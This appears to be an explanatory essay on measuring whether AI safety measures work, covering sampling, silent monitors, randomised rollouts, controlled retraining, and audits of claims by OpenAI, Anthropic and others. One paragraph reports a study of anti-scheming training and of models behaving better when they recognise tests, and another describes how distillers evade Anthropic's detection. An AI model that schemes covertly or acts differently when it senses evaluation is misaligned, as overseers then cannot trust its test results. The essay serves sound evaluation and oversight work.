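A large chatbot service has half a million conversations within hours, more than people can read. The evaluator can have a classifier flag suspicious conversations and send a larger share of those to reviewers. Suppose it flags 1% of conversations and catches 80% of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.8% among flagged conversations, compared with 0.01% among all conversations.

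| What reviewers read | Conversations read per group | Traffic needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 471,000 | 471,000 |
| The most efficient mix of flagged and unflagged | 134,000 | 2.2 million |
| Flagged conversations only | 5,850 | 585,000 |

Oversampling therefore reduces the number of conversations evaluators have to read, but not the amount of traffic they need. Reading only flagged conversations cuts the work by a factor of 80, but it measures the effect only in those conversations. If retraining moves failures into conversations that the classifier doesn't flag, the evaluator will miss them.

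The mix of flagged and unflagged conversations can represent all conversations if the evaluator corrects for the unequal sampling. In this example, reviewers read every flagged conversation and one in 20 of the unflagged ones, so each failure they find in an unflagged conversation counts as 20. The sample without the measure would contain only two or three such failures, so one reviewer's mistake could noticeably change the estimate. A cautious evaluator would read more unflagged conversations than the formula gives.

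*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate the prevalence of such content. Risk scores make some posts more likely to be sampled but are never used to decide whether a post counts as a violation. Every post has some chance of selection, including those without a score. The estimate weights each sampled post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

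A language model can read the conversations, but Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content is violating and a labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of all recorded violations are false. With 1 failure per 10,000 conversations, the same error rate would make ten of every eleven recorded failures false. Halving the true failure rate would then lower the recorded rate by about 5%, and detecting that fall would take nearly 7 million conversations per group. Having people check the flagged cases avoids the need for most of those extra conversations.

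### A monitor that sometimes stays silent

An evaluator can run a monitor on all traffic and randomize, at the first alert in each session, whether it intervenes or only records the alert. The evaluator then compares the two groups of sessions. If the monitor changes nothing before its first alert, it has no effect on sessions without one, so the evaluator can ignore them. With the numbers above, about 5,850 sessions with an alert per group would be enough.

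The evaluator has to count everything that happens after the first alert, not just the next reply. A blocked user may rephrase the request and succeed ten minutes later. Later alerts can't be compared directly, because the intervention has changed who is still talking and what they are asking.

A trial in Nairobi used a similar arrangement, although its AI monitored clinicians rather than a chatbot. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) evaluated AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda Health gave access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics it runs. For the rest, the tool ran in the background and logged the alerts they would have seen.

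Those silent records provided a comparison that ordinary patient records couldn't. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians to use it, that share fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among those without, so a general improvement in Penda's clinics can't explain the fall.

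The share of unresolved red alerts is still a poor measure of care, because a clinician can turn the light green by writing a better note. Korom and colleagues also had 108 doctors judge a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table gives results for the main period, from March onwards.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
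|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Penda randomised clinicians, not visits, and one careless clinician can produce many errors. Adjusting for this hardly changed the estimates for diagnosis and treatment, but the estimate for history-taking fell to 25%. The reviewing doctors saw only the notes, so some of the gain may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

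Penda also coached the clinicians who had the tool, showing them how they ranked against their peers and recognising those who used it well. In February, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. The 13% reduction is therefore the effect of alerts and coaching together, and a clinic that only installs the software shouldn't expect as much. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it, and several of the researchers work for Penda.

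### Rolling out in random order

When a developer has to launch region by region or customer by customer, it can randomize the order. In this design, called a stepped wedge, every group has the measure by the end. In the invented example below, the untreated rate starts at 50 and falls by 4 a month, and the measure lowers it by another 5 wherever it is active. Bold figures mark months with the measure.

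| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | **41** | **37** | **33** | **29** |
| B | 50 | 46 | **37** | **33** | **29** |
| C | 50 | 46 | 42 | **33** | **29** |
| D | 50 | 46 | 42 | 38 | **29** |

The bold figures average 33 and the others 46, so a simple comparison gives an effect of −13. Most of that difference comes from the decline, because the months with the measure come later. Comparing regions within a single month gives −5 every time. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) calls this a vertical comparison, and uses "horizontal" for a comparison of one group before and after its switch. Only the vertical comparison preserves the benefit of randomisation. The paper recommends relying mainly on the period when some groups have the measure and others don't, which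 here excludes months 1 and 5.

Evaluators don't always handle the trend properly. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* reviewed ten completed analyses from 2010 to 2014. Only six reported how the outcome changed over time, and one did not adjust for it.

Having few regions also makes the evidence weak, however many conversations each contains. Four regions can go in 24 orders, so even if the real order gives the clearest effect of all, that would happen by chance one time in 24 if the measure did nothing. With three regions, it would be one time in six. A developer with hundreds of business customers could get much stronger evidence by staggering the rollout across them instead.

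A region that has just had a serious incident will want the measure immediately, and if it gets the measure ahead of the planned order, regression to the mean will bias the comparison again. Some measures take weeks to work, so a short step would record their drawbacks but not their benefits. Hargreaves and colleagues warn that a stepped wedge also requires repeated training and gives the team introducing the measure a growing workload. For a software change those demands are small, and the main disadvantage is that region D has to wait.

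### Training the same checkpoint twice

A developer can't randomise users before a model exists, but can still run a controlled test of its training. The developer trains two copies of one checkpoint (a saved, partly trained model), one with the safety method and one without, then gives both the same prompts. The control copy should get an equal amount of other training in place of the safety method, or the developer will mistake the effect of any extra training for an effect of the safety method.

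*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows why the choice of control matters. It tested four versions of the small model VibeThinker-3B on 200 prompts, eight times each. The starting model gave unsafe replies 15.4% of the time and the most successful version 9.9%, a relative fall of 36%. Another version used the same data, reward and random seed as the most successful one but lacked one component of the method, called an anchor. Its rate was 13.8%, so the anchor accounts for a 28% fall from that rate.

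Training also introduces chance, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples, and different seeds produce different models. Testing one model on more prompts doesn't measure this variation, so the developer has to repeat the training with different seeds. *DACE* (2026) did so with three seeds for each of two safety methods. On one set of attacks, the methods differed by 2.9 percentage points, while the standard deviations between seeds were 0.74 and 0.13 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The methods' differences in following instructions and answering harmless requests were small enough to attribute to the choice of seeds.

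Repeated training is expensive, and many researchers skip it. *SafeBranch* (2026), which trains AI agents that act in a simulated environment, used one seed because the simulator cost too much to run. It also chose each method's best checkpoint using the same 32 tasks behind some of its reported results. Safety rose and fell during training, so choosing the best of several checkpoints inflates the score, just as choosing the best of several months does.

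Another weakness is that both copies face tests rather than users, and they may behave better when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training against scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers don't share. They compared models before and after the training and asked how much of the fall in covert behaviour came from models recognising the tests. A control copy given neutral training of the same length could show whether training in general makes models better at spotting tests, but it couldn't rule out that the model learned what such tests look like from the anti-scheming examples.

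### The safety summaries in ChatGPT

OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of safety summaries reports improvements of 52% (harm to others) and 39% (suicide and self-harm) without naming a baseline. The most likely baseline is GPT-5.5 Instant, the model tested, without the updates. OpenAI also doesn't give the rates before and after or the number of test conversations. The model's system card can't supply the missing information, because OpenAI ran the tests in it without system-level safeguards.

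It is also unclear whether 52% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. Because the later share of safe responses cannot exceed 100%, the earlier share was at most 66% if the increase is relative and at most 48% if it is in percentage points. A relative increase of 52% could also describe very different results. A rise from 20% to 30.4% would remove 13% of the unsafe responses, while a rise from 60% to 91.2% would remove 78%.

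The announcement reports that in long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Most of those gains presumably came from training, because summaries carry information between conversations and so probably did little within a single one.

OpenAI could separate the two parts by testing all four combinations on the same model and prompts. With invented figures, the shares of safe responses might be:

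| | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Without summaries | 50% | 55% |
| With summaries | 52% | 76% |

The combined improvement from 50% to 76% is 52% in relative terms. But the summaries add only 2 percentage points to a model that hasn't learned to use them and 21 to one that has. OpenAI can evidently switch the summaries off, because it compared everyday responses with and without them. It found no meaningful user preference.

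### The case against withholding

A holdback leaves some people without protection that the developer believes they need. In the sample-size example, 471,000 conversations without the measure would produce about 24 more harmful replies than the same number with it. A smaller holdback group reduces this harm. If only 5% of users go without the measure, the test needs about 322,000 conversations in that group and 6.1 million in the other, and the expected number of extra harmful replies falls to 16. That is still serious if the replies encourage suicide, and the users in the holdback group never agreed to take part.

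Developers can answer that they seldom reach everyone at once. Waymo took twelve days to update its fleet, and randomizing the order would not have lengthened the average wait. The ethics committee for the Nairobi study reasoned similarly when it required no extra consent from patients, because they received the care they would have had in the phased rollout anyway. But this argument justifies only the delay that would have happened regardless. If engineers could finish in twelve days and the evaluator wants three months, the other eleven weeks need a different justification.

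Delaying a measure for some groups is justified only by real uncertainty about whether it helps. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) presents rollouts in random order as particularly suitable when people expect an intervention to do more good than harm, since everybody eventually gets it. Hargreaves and colleagues reply, in effect, that if the benefit is already clear and the purpose is only to measure it, even delaying the intervention is unethical. They are right, because protection that starts in month 5 does not help a person harmed in month 3.

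Uncertainty about whether a tool helps is often justified, even after a promising study. AI Consult looked beneficial in the first Nairobi study, so a second trial tested whether patients recovered better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 for this trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. According to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, although documentation and treatment planning improved. If the groups were equal in size and the visits were independent, the tool's effect on the failure rate could plausibly range from a reduction of 0.4 percentage points to an increase of 0.8. The trial therefore did not show that patients without the tool were worse off, though a modest benefit from the tool remains possible.

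A monitor that worked in development can also fail outright on live cases. *The silent trial* reports on a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its accuracy score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on live cases. Letting that version influence treatment would not have protected any patients. The live patients differed in age from those in development, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for this, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

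OpenAI's safer mode for under-18s, launched in August 2026, may be another example. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reported that Common Sense Media tested more than 4,000 prompts and found that referrals to crisis hotlines dropped after the launch. Chatterjee (2026), in *Report says teen safety features on ChatGPT don't work*, adds that refusals of explicit sexual role-play improved, and that OpenAI has serious concerns about the testers' methods. The drop in referrals comes from a before-and-after comparison, so another change to ChatGPT may have caused it. A holdback group of teenagers could have settled the question, but those teenagers would have gone without the new protections.

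Stopping rules limit the exposure of the group without the measure by letting the evaluator end the test as soon as the answer is clear. Each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator has to require stronger evidence before stopping. With five evenly spaced looks, the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors would produce a false alarm 14% of the time, and a common correction raises the threshold to 2.41 at every look. For rare harms, stopping rules help mainly when the benefit is large. If 10 failures are expected in 100,000 conversations without the measure, a measure that prevents nine-tenths of them would be expected to leave 1 in the same number of conversations. That difference would be large enough to stop the test and give everyone the measure. The test would have to continue if the measure only halved failures to 5.

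Some of the opposition may be to experiments in general. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found across 16 studies that people often accepted either of two untested policies for everyone but disapproved of a randomised comparison between them. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute this. They report that the effect disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested once they corrected the analysis. Either way, launching an untested measure for everyone also exposes people to a risk, and makes that risk harder for the developer to detect.

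Withholding a safety measure is wrong when good evidence already shows that it works and the developer could give it to everyone now. This applies to repairs for identified defects, such as fixing the software that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses. Withholding is also wrong when the test is too small to give an answer, because the holdback group would bear the risk for nothing. A company with 20,000 conversations a month would need almost four years to detect the halving in the example.

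Withholding an intervention is hardest to justify when a silent monitor has identified a particular person in danger. Recording that a user is probably suicidal and deliberately doing nothing is much harder to defend than not having looked. The developer can let the monitor act on every clear case and randomise whether it acts only in borderline ones, where a needless intervention may also do harm. This measures the effect only near the threshold for intervening, but the developer needs that evidence to decide whether to lower the threshold.

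## Judging a published claim from what its author discloses

Most readers of a safety claim can't set up a holdback or rerun the old model, because only the developer has the data. They can still work out how large an error or a hidden trend would have to be for the reported gain to disappear. An outsider can audit a claim in four steps:

1. Restate it as a rate: "harmful events per unit of use fell from A in one dated period to B in another, as counted by this instrument".
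2. List whatever the published figures leave blank. It is often the dates, the denominator or the other changes that the developer made at the time.
3. For each rival explanation, calculate how large it would have to be to produce the whole fall, and compare that with what is known about its likely size.
4. Choose the strongest wording that the evidence still supports.

For a trend, the calculation in step 3 is:

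monthly decline that would erase the gain = 1 − (1 − claimed reduction)^(1/m)

Here m is the number of months from the middle of the "before" period to the middle of the "after" period.

| Claimed reduction | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 38% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 65% | 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 90% | 54% | 32% | 17% |
| 99% | 78% | 54% | 32% |

In the invented series, the claimed reduction is 38% and m is 6, so a steady decline of about 8% a month would account for all of it. The rate was already falling by 5.6% a month before the launch, which is close enough to make the claim doubtful. A 20% reduction measured over a year is even weaker evidence, since a decline of 2% a month would account for it and few outsiders could rule that out.

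The effects of baseline selection and changes in detection are simpler to check. If the baseline was twice the usual level, a return to normal looks like a 50% reduction, and so does a halving of the share of harmful events that the developer's instrument catches. Together they would produce an apparent fall of 75%, because the two effects multiply.

The wording then depends on which of these explanations the reader can exclude.

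| Wording | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| "The developer recorded fewer cases" | Two counts, with their dates |
| "The rate fell" | The same instrument and a matching denominator in both periods |
| "The rate fell by more than the earlier trend predicts" | The start date and a series from before the launch |
| "The measure caused this much of the fall" | A credible counterfactual, such as a holdback group, that differs only in the measure |

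### Anthropic's claim about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic accuses rivals of doing it to Claude without permission, through networks of fake accounts. These distillers most want Claude's reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers "by around 90 to 99%". *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a more specific version, in which the number of reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) that distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

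Restated as a monthly rate, the claim is that the number of reasoning tokens taken by distillers fell from some number A in an earlier period to between A/100 and A/10 by October 2026. The headline figures don't include A, the dates of the earlier period or the method of counting. They also don't show whether the range from A/100 to A/10 reflects differences between campaigns or uncertainty about the total.

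The range of 90 to 99% is wide, because ten times as much still gets out at 90% as at 99%. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that campaigns by three Chinese companies involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A 90% reduction would leave about 1.6 million of those exchanges, and a 99% reduction about 160,000. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says that distillers aim for millions of responses, so a 90% reduction might still leave them with a useful amount.

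The size of a reported reduction also depends on what is counted. "Data harvested" and "reasoning tokens" are different quantities, and distillers who can't get the reasoning may collect more of the final answers. Suppose they used to take 60 million reasoning tokens and 40 million answer tokens a month, and now take 0.6 million and 60 million. Reasoning tokens have fallen by 99%, but the total has fallen by only 39%.

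#### Could a trend or a peak explain it?

An existing downward trend is unlikely to explain the tenfold fall. Anthropic says the progress came "in recent months". If that means three months, extraction would already have had to be falling by 54% a month, and if it means six, by 32% a month. At the invented series' rate of 5.6% a month, a tenfold fall would take about 40 months. The available evidence also suggests that extraction was rising, since in February Anthropic described the campaigns as growing in intensity. If extraction would otherwise have doubled, a recorded tenfold fall means the safeguards cut it twentyfold.

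A peak is more plausible, because a few very large campaigns make up most of the volume. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February post. If the three companies' campaigns had run during the same weeks and MiniMax had then finished collecting, the total would have fallen by about 80%, or fivefold, without any new safeguard. *28.8 Million Claude Queries*, in the newsletter exitfundweekly, reports Anthropic's allegation of an even larger campaign, in which nearly 25,000 fake accounts generated 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or 640,000 a day. If those 45 days were the baseline, a tenfold fall would still leave 64,000 a day, or 2.9 million over another 45 days, nearly as many as the other two companies' campaigns in the February post combined.

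These figures count exchanges, not reasoning tokens. Anthropic may have used a long average or compared similar campaigns, in which case a single peak would matter much less. A monthly series would show which method it used.

#### How undetected extraction would appear

Undetected extraction would make a safety measure look successful. Anthropic says that a distiller's prompt may seem harmless on its own, and that the pattern only becomes visible when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A distiller who varies the prompts more and spreads them over more accounts could therefore be counted as ordinary traffic. Distillers do adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

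The recorded amount is the true amount multiplied by the share that Anthropic detects. Suppose it used to detect 80% of extraction. The true reduction then depends on the share it detects now:

| Share detected now | True reduction if the recorded fall is 90% | True reduction if the recorded fall is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 40% | 80% | 98% |
| 20% | 60% | 96% |
| 8% | 0% | 90% |

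Detection would have to drop to a tenth of its former level to account for the whole 90% fall, and to a hundredth to account for the 99% fall. But a smaller loss of detection is enough if the "before" period was also a peak. If the end of one big campaign caused a fivefold fall and the share detected halved, the two together would produce the whole 90% fall. For the 99% fall, the same combination would leave a tenfold reduction unexplained.

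The recorded fall could also understate the true one. If the new tools raised the share detected from 40% to 80%, a recorded fall of 90% would mean a true fall of 95%.

The false-positive rate of less than 0.1% that Anthropic reports for its safety system doesn't help here. It concerns legitimate requests that the system blocks by mistake, not the extraction it misses. To estimate the misses, Anthropic could hire testers to run disguised campaigns of known size. It could also compare two independent ways of finding distillers, such as a classifier that reads requests and an investigation of payment records. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way:

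estimated total = found by the first method × found by the second ÷ found by both

Suppose that before the safeguards the classifier finds 60 campaigns and the payment records reveal 50, with 40 on both lists. The estimated total is 75, and the classifier catches 80% of them. Afterwards the classifier finds 12 and the payment records reveal 10, with 2 on both lists, so the estimated total is 60 and the classifier catches only 20%. The classifier finds 80% fewer campaigns than before, but the estimated total has fallen by only 20%. An overlap of 2 is far too small for a precise estimate, and if both methods tend to find the same careless distillers, the true total is higher. Even so, a shrinking overlap would be a useful warning that the classifier may be missing a larger share of campaigns.

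#### Which safeguard did it?

As part of the same effort, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to The Straits Times. The Tribune reports that the company also restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, introduced a two-stage classifier, capped usage and began charging for blocked requests. On a support page, Anthropic describes another change, aimed at users who edit earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude print encrypted reasoning.

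Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the protections arrived gradually with the latest generations of Claude, so there is no single launch date and the models changed as well. The charges for blocked requests, which it dates to 24 September, had been in force for only 18 days when Anthropic published its figures, so they can't explain much of a fall that took months. The effect of bans is harder to isolate. If Anthropic was already banning accounts at the same pace during the baseline period, the counterfactual should include those bans, and only additional bans count towards the effect.

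The claim therefore supports saying that Anthropic estimates distillers get at least 90% less of Claude's reasoning than before it introduced a package of safeguards. The package probably caused a large part of that fall, because blocking requests directly prevents extraction and no ordinary trend is fast enough to explain the drop. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, although some of those will have been repeated attempts at the same request. The evidence doesn't support a percentage for any single safeguard, and the overall percentage depends on how well Anthropic can recognise distillers who are trying to hide. Clubic points out that the evaluations are internal and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will withstand new techniques.

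### Seventeen events in the history of driverless cars

Outside researchers who evaluate many measures at once have a different problem, because the public record gives them thousands of possible comparisons. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and compared incident risk in the six months before and after 17 events.

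A researcher who uses the same window for every event can't pick the most favorable window for each one. But unless the researcher fixed the length in advance, they could still have chosen six months because it gave clearer results than three or twelve.

Testing 17 events also creates 17 chances of a false alarm. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. In a similar analysis of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues correct for this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. Under the usual procedure, if only one of 17 events stands out, its p-value has to be below about 0.003 instead of 0.05.

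The corrected test is hard to pass with so few incidents. Seventy-five incidents in 128 months averages about 3.5 per six months, or seven in the year around an event. If all seven came before the event, the two-sided p-value for the counts would be 0.016, which is still too high to pass. An average event would therefore almost certainly produce a null result, even if it had ended all incidents.

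Neither precaution deals with several other problems:

- The windows overlap. Seventeen events with a year around each would need 204 months, and the data cover 128. Some months have to count as "after" one event and "before" another.
- Some events follow a crisis. Abraham and colleagues found that incident levels rose sharply with fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 and returned to baseline within 6 to 12 months. A regulator who acts just after such a crash will seem to have reduced the risk.
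- Exposure changes. Uber suspended all its autonomous driving after the 2018 death, and a car in a garage has no incidents. Abraham and colleagues write that their California mileage data cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so those data can't correct a comparison around 2018.
- The database collects incidents that the press reported. Its monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collisions that companies must report to California, so a fall after an event may be a fall in press coverage.

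The deepfake result has similar weaknesses. Risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 (corrected p = 0.002), whereas broader efforts from 2022 to 2024, such as the EU AI Act, had no effect or were followed by a rise. Abraham and colleagues conclude that measures work when they reach a platform that controls distribution. That may be right, but the raw number of incidents was still close to zero in 2020. "Risk" here is also what remains after adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, so it could fall because the software became more popular. The later measures arrived after deepfakes had taken off, when the expected course of risk without any intervention was much worse.

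Abraham and colleagues are careful to present their numbers as indications of plausible dynamics rather than precise measurements. They report that the number of vehicle incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles declined, and suggest that growing deployment explains the raw count. Dividing by miles is the right correction, but the decline had a p-value of 0.27, so chance could explain it. The dates also need checking, because the comparison with California's records covers January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they count 85.

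For any one of the 17 events, the comparison can show that the press reported fewer incidents in the six months after it than in the six months before. A researcher would need mileage for both periods, and a comparison with places or companies that the event did not affect, to say that the event made driverless cars safer.

### What developers should disclose

Much of the guesswork in these audits would be unnecessary if developers published a few items with every percentage:

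- the full series by week or month, starting at least a year before the launch, with numerators and denominators rather than percentages alone
- every baseline they considered, including the rejected ones, with the result each gives and the reason for rejecting it (a specification curve can show them all at once)
- a dated list of other changes that reached the same users, such as new models, account bans, price changes and updates to the grader
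- results with and without the measure, on the same model and the same cases
- an estimate of the share of harmful events that the instrument catches, before and after

The first three disclosures take little work, since the developer needed that information to calculate the percentage. A developer with less than a year of data can publish what it has. Reporting results with and without the measure takes more work, and researchers have made a detailed proposal for doing so.

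Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies test every frontier model twice. The pre-mitigation version has no safeguards and refuses nothing, while the post-mitigation version has its refusal training and filters. Because the baseline is a version of the model rather than an earlier period, trends and changes in the users can't affect the comparison. Companies often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so the unprotected version may never have existed, in which case the company has to build one for the test.

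A test result from only before or only after mitigation can mislead. A model may give little dangerous help because its safeguards work or because it knows too little, and only the first reason offers any reassurance about a more capable successor. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with tests of four models on chemistry questions and realistic dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they used the chemistry score as a substitute for the pre-mitigation test they recommend.

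Comparing a model with and without safeguards measures the combined effect of all the safeguards, not just the latest one. Suppose a model complies with 90% of dangerous requests without safeguards, 20% with last year's safeguards and 10% with this year's. The company could advertise a reduction of 89% or 50%, depending on the baseline. The 50% figure measures the effect of this year's change, and the company can only produce it by keeping last year's safeguards and running them on the current model.

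Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025 and found only one report, OpenAI's on o1, with detailed pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" version of Claude without defining the term, and gave no post-mitigation results. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Meta gave a single sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model.

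OpenAI's 2026 system cards partly meet the proposal. Some of their figures, such as those for GPT-5.5 Instant without system-level safeguards, can serve as the "before" measurement for a monitor or a filter. They aren't pre-mitigation results in Bowen and colleagues' sense, because the models had already had safety training. To complete the comparison for a monitor, OpenAI would have to report the same tests with the monitor switched on. To measure the effect of the safety training, it would also have to test a version of the model that never had that training.

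Regulation could make such comparisons routine. According to Bowen and colleagues, the second draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asked companies to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, did not explicitly require this comparison.

### Reasons for withholding data

Security is the strongest reason for keeping some of this private, because a detailed account of which dangerous requests succeed would help people who want to make them. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify some secrecy. They suggest that companies publish at least whether a model crossed a threshold fixed in advance, and give the detailed methods and results to government bodies that can verify them. A threshold result is enough for deciding whether to release a model, but it's of little use for judging a before-and-after claim, because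 a model can improve a great deal, or get worse, without crossing the threshold.

For distillation, even totals can be sensitive, because a distiller knows how much it took. If it took 5 billion tokens in a month for which Anthropic publishes a detected total of 2 billion, it learns that Anthropic missed most of its campaign. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing an index, with the first month set to 100, after a delay of a few months. Readers could then see whether the "before" period was a peak and whether the fall coincided with the safeguards, while distillers would learn little of use. The estimated share of extraction that goes undetected is more dangerous to publish, but an outside auditor could check it in confidence.

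Commercial harm is a weaker reason for withholding data. NHTSA gave this reason when it withheld Tesla's Autosteer data, and outsiders could not find the missing miles until a lawsuit forced the release. Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding how many customers they have or how much traffic a product gets, but a monthly rate per 10,000 conversations reveals neither, provided the company gives a margin of error or a minimum sample size. Privacy seldom justifies withholding monthly totals, though it is a good reason not to publish conversations.

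A company may have sound reasons to keep all these numbers private. Readers then can't check the percentage, so the company should claim only that it recorded fewer cases or that it believes the measure helped.
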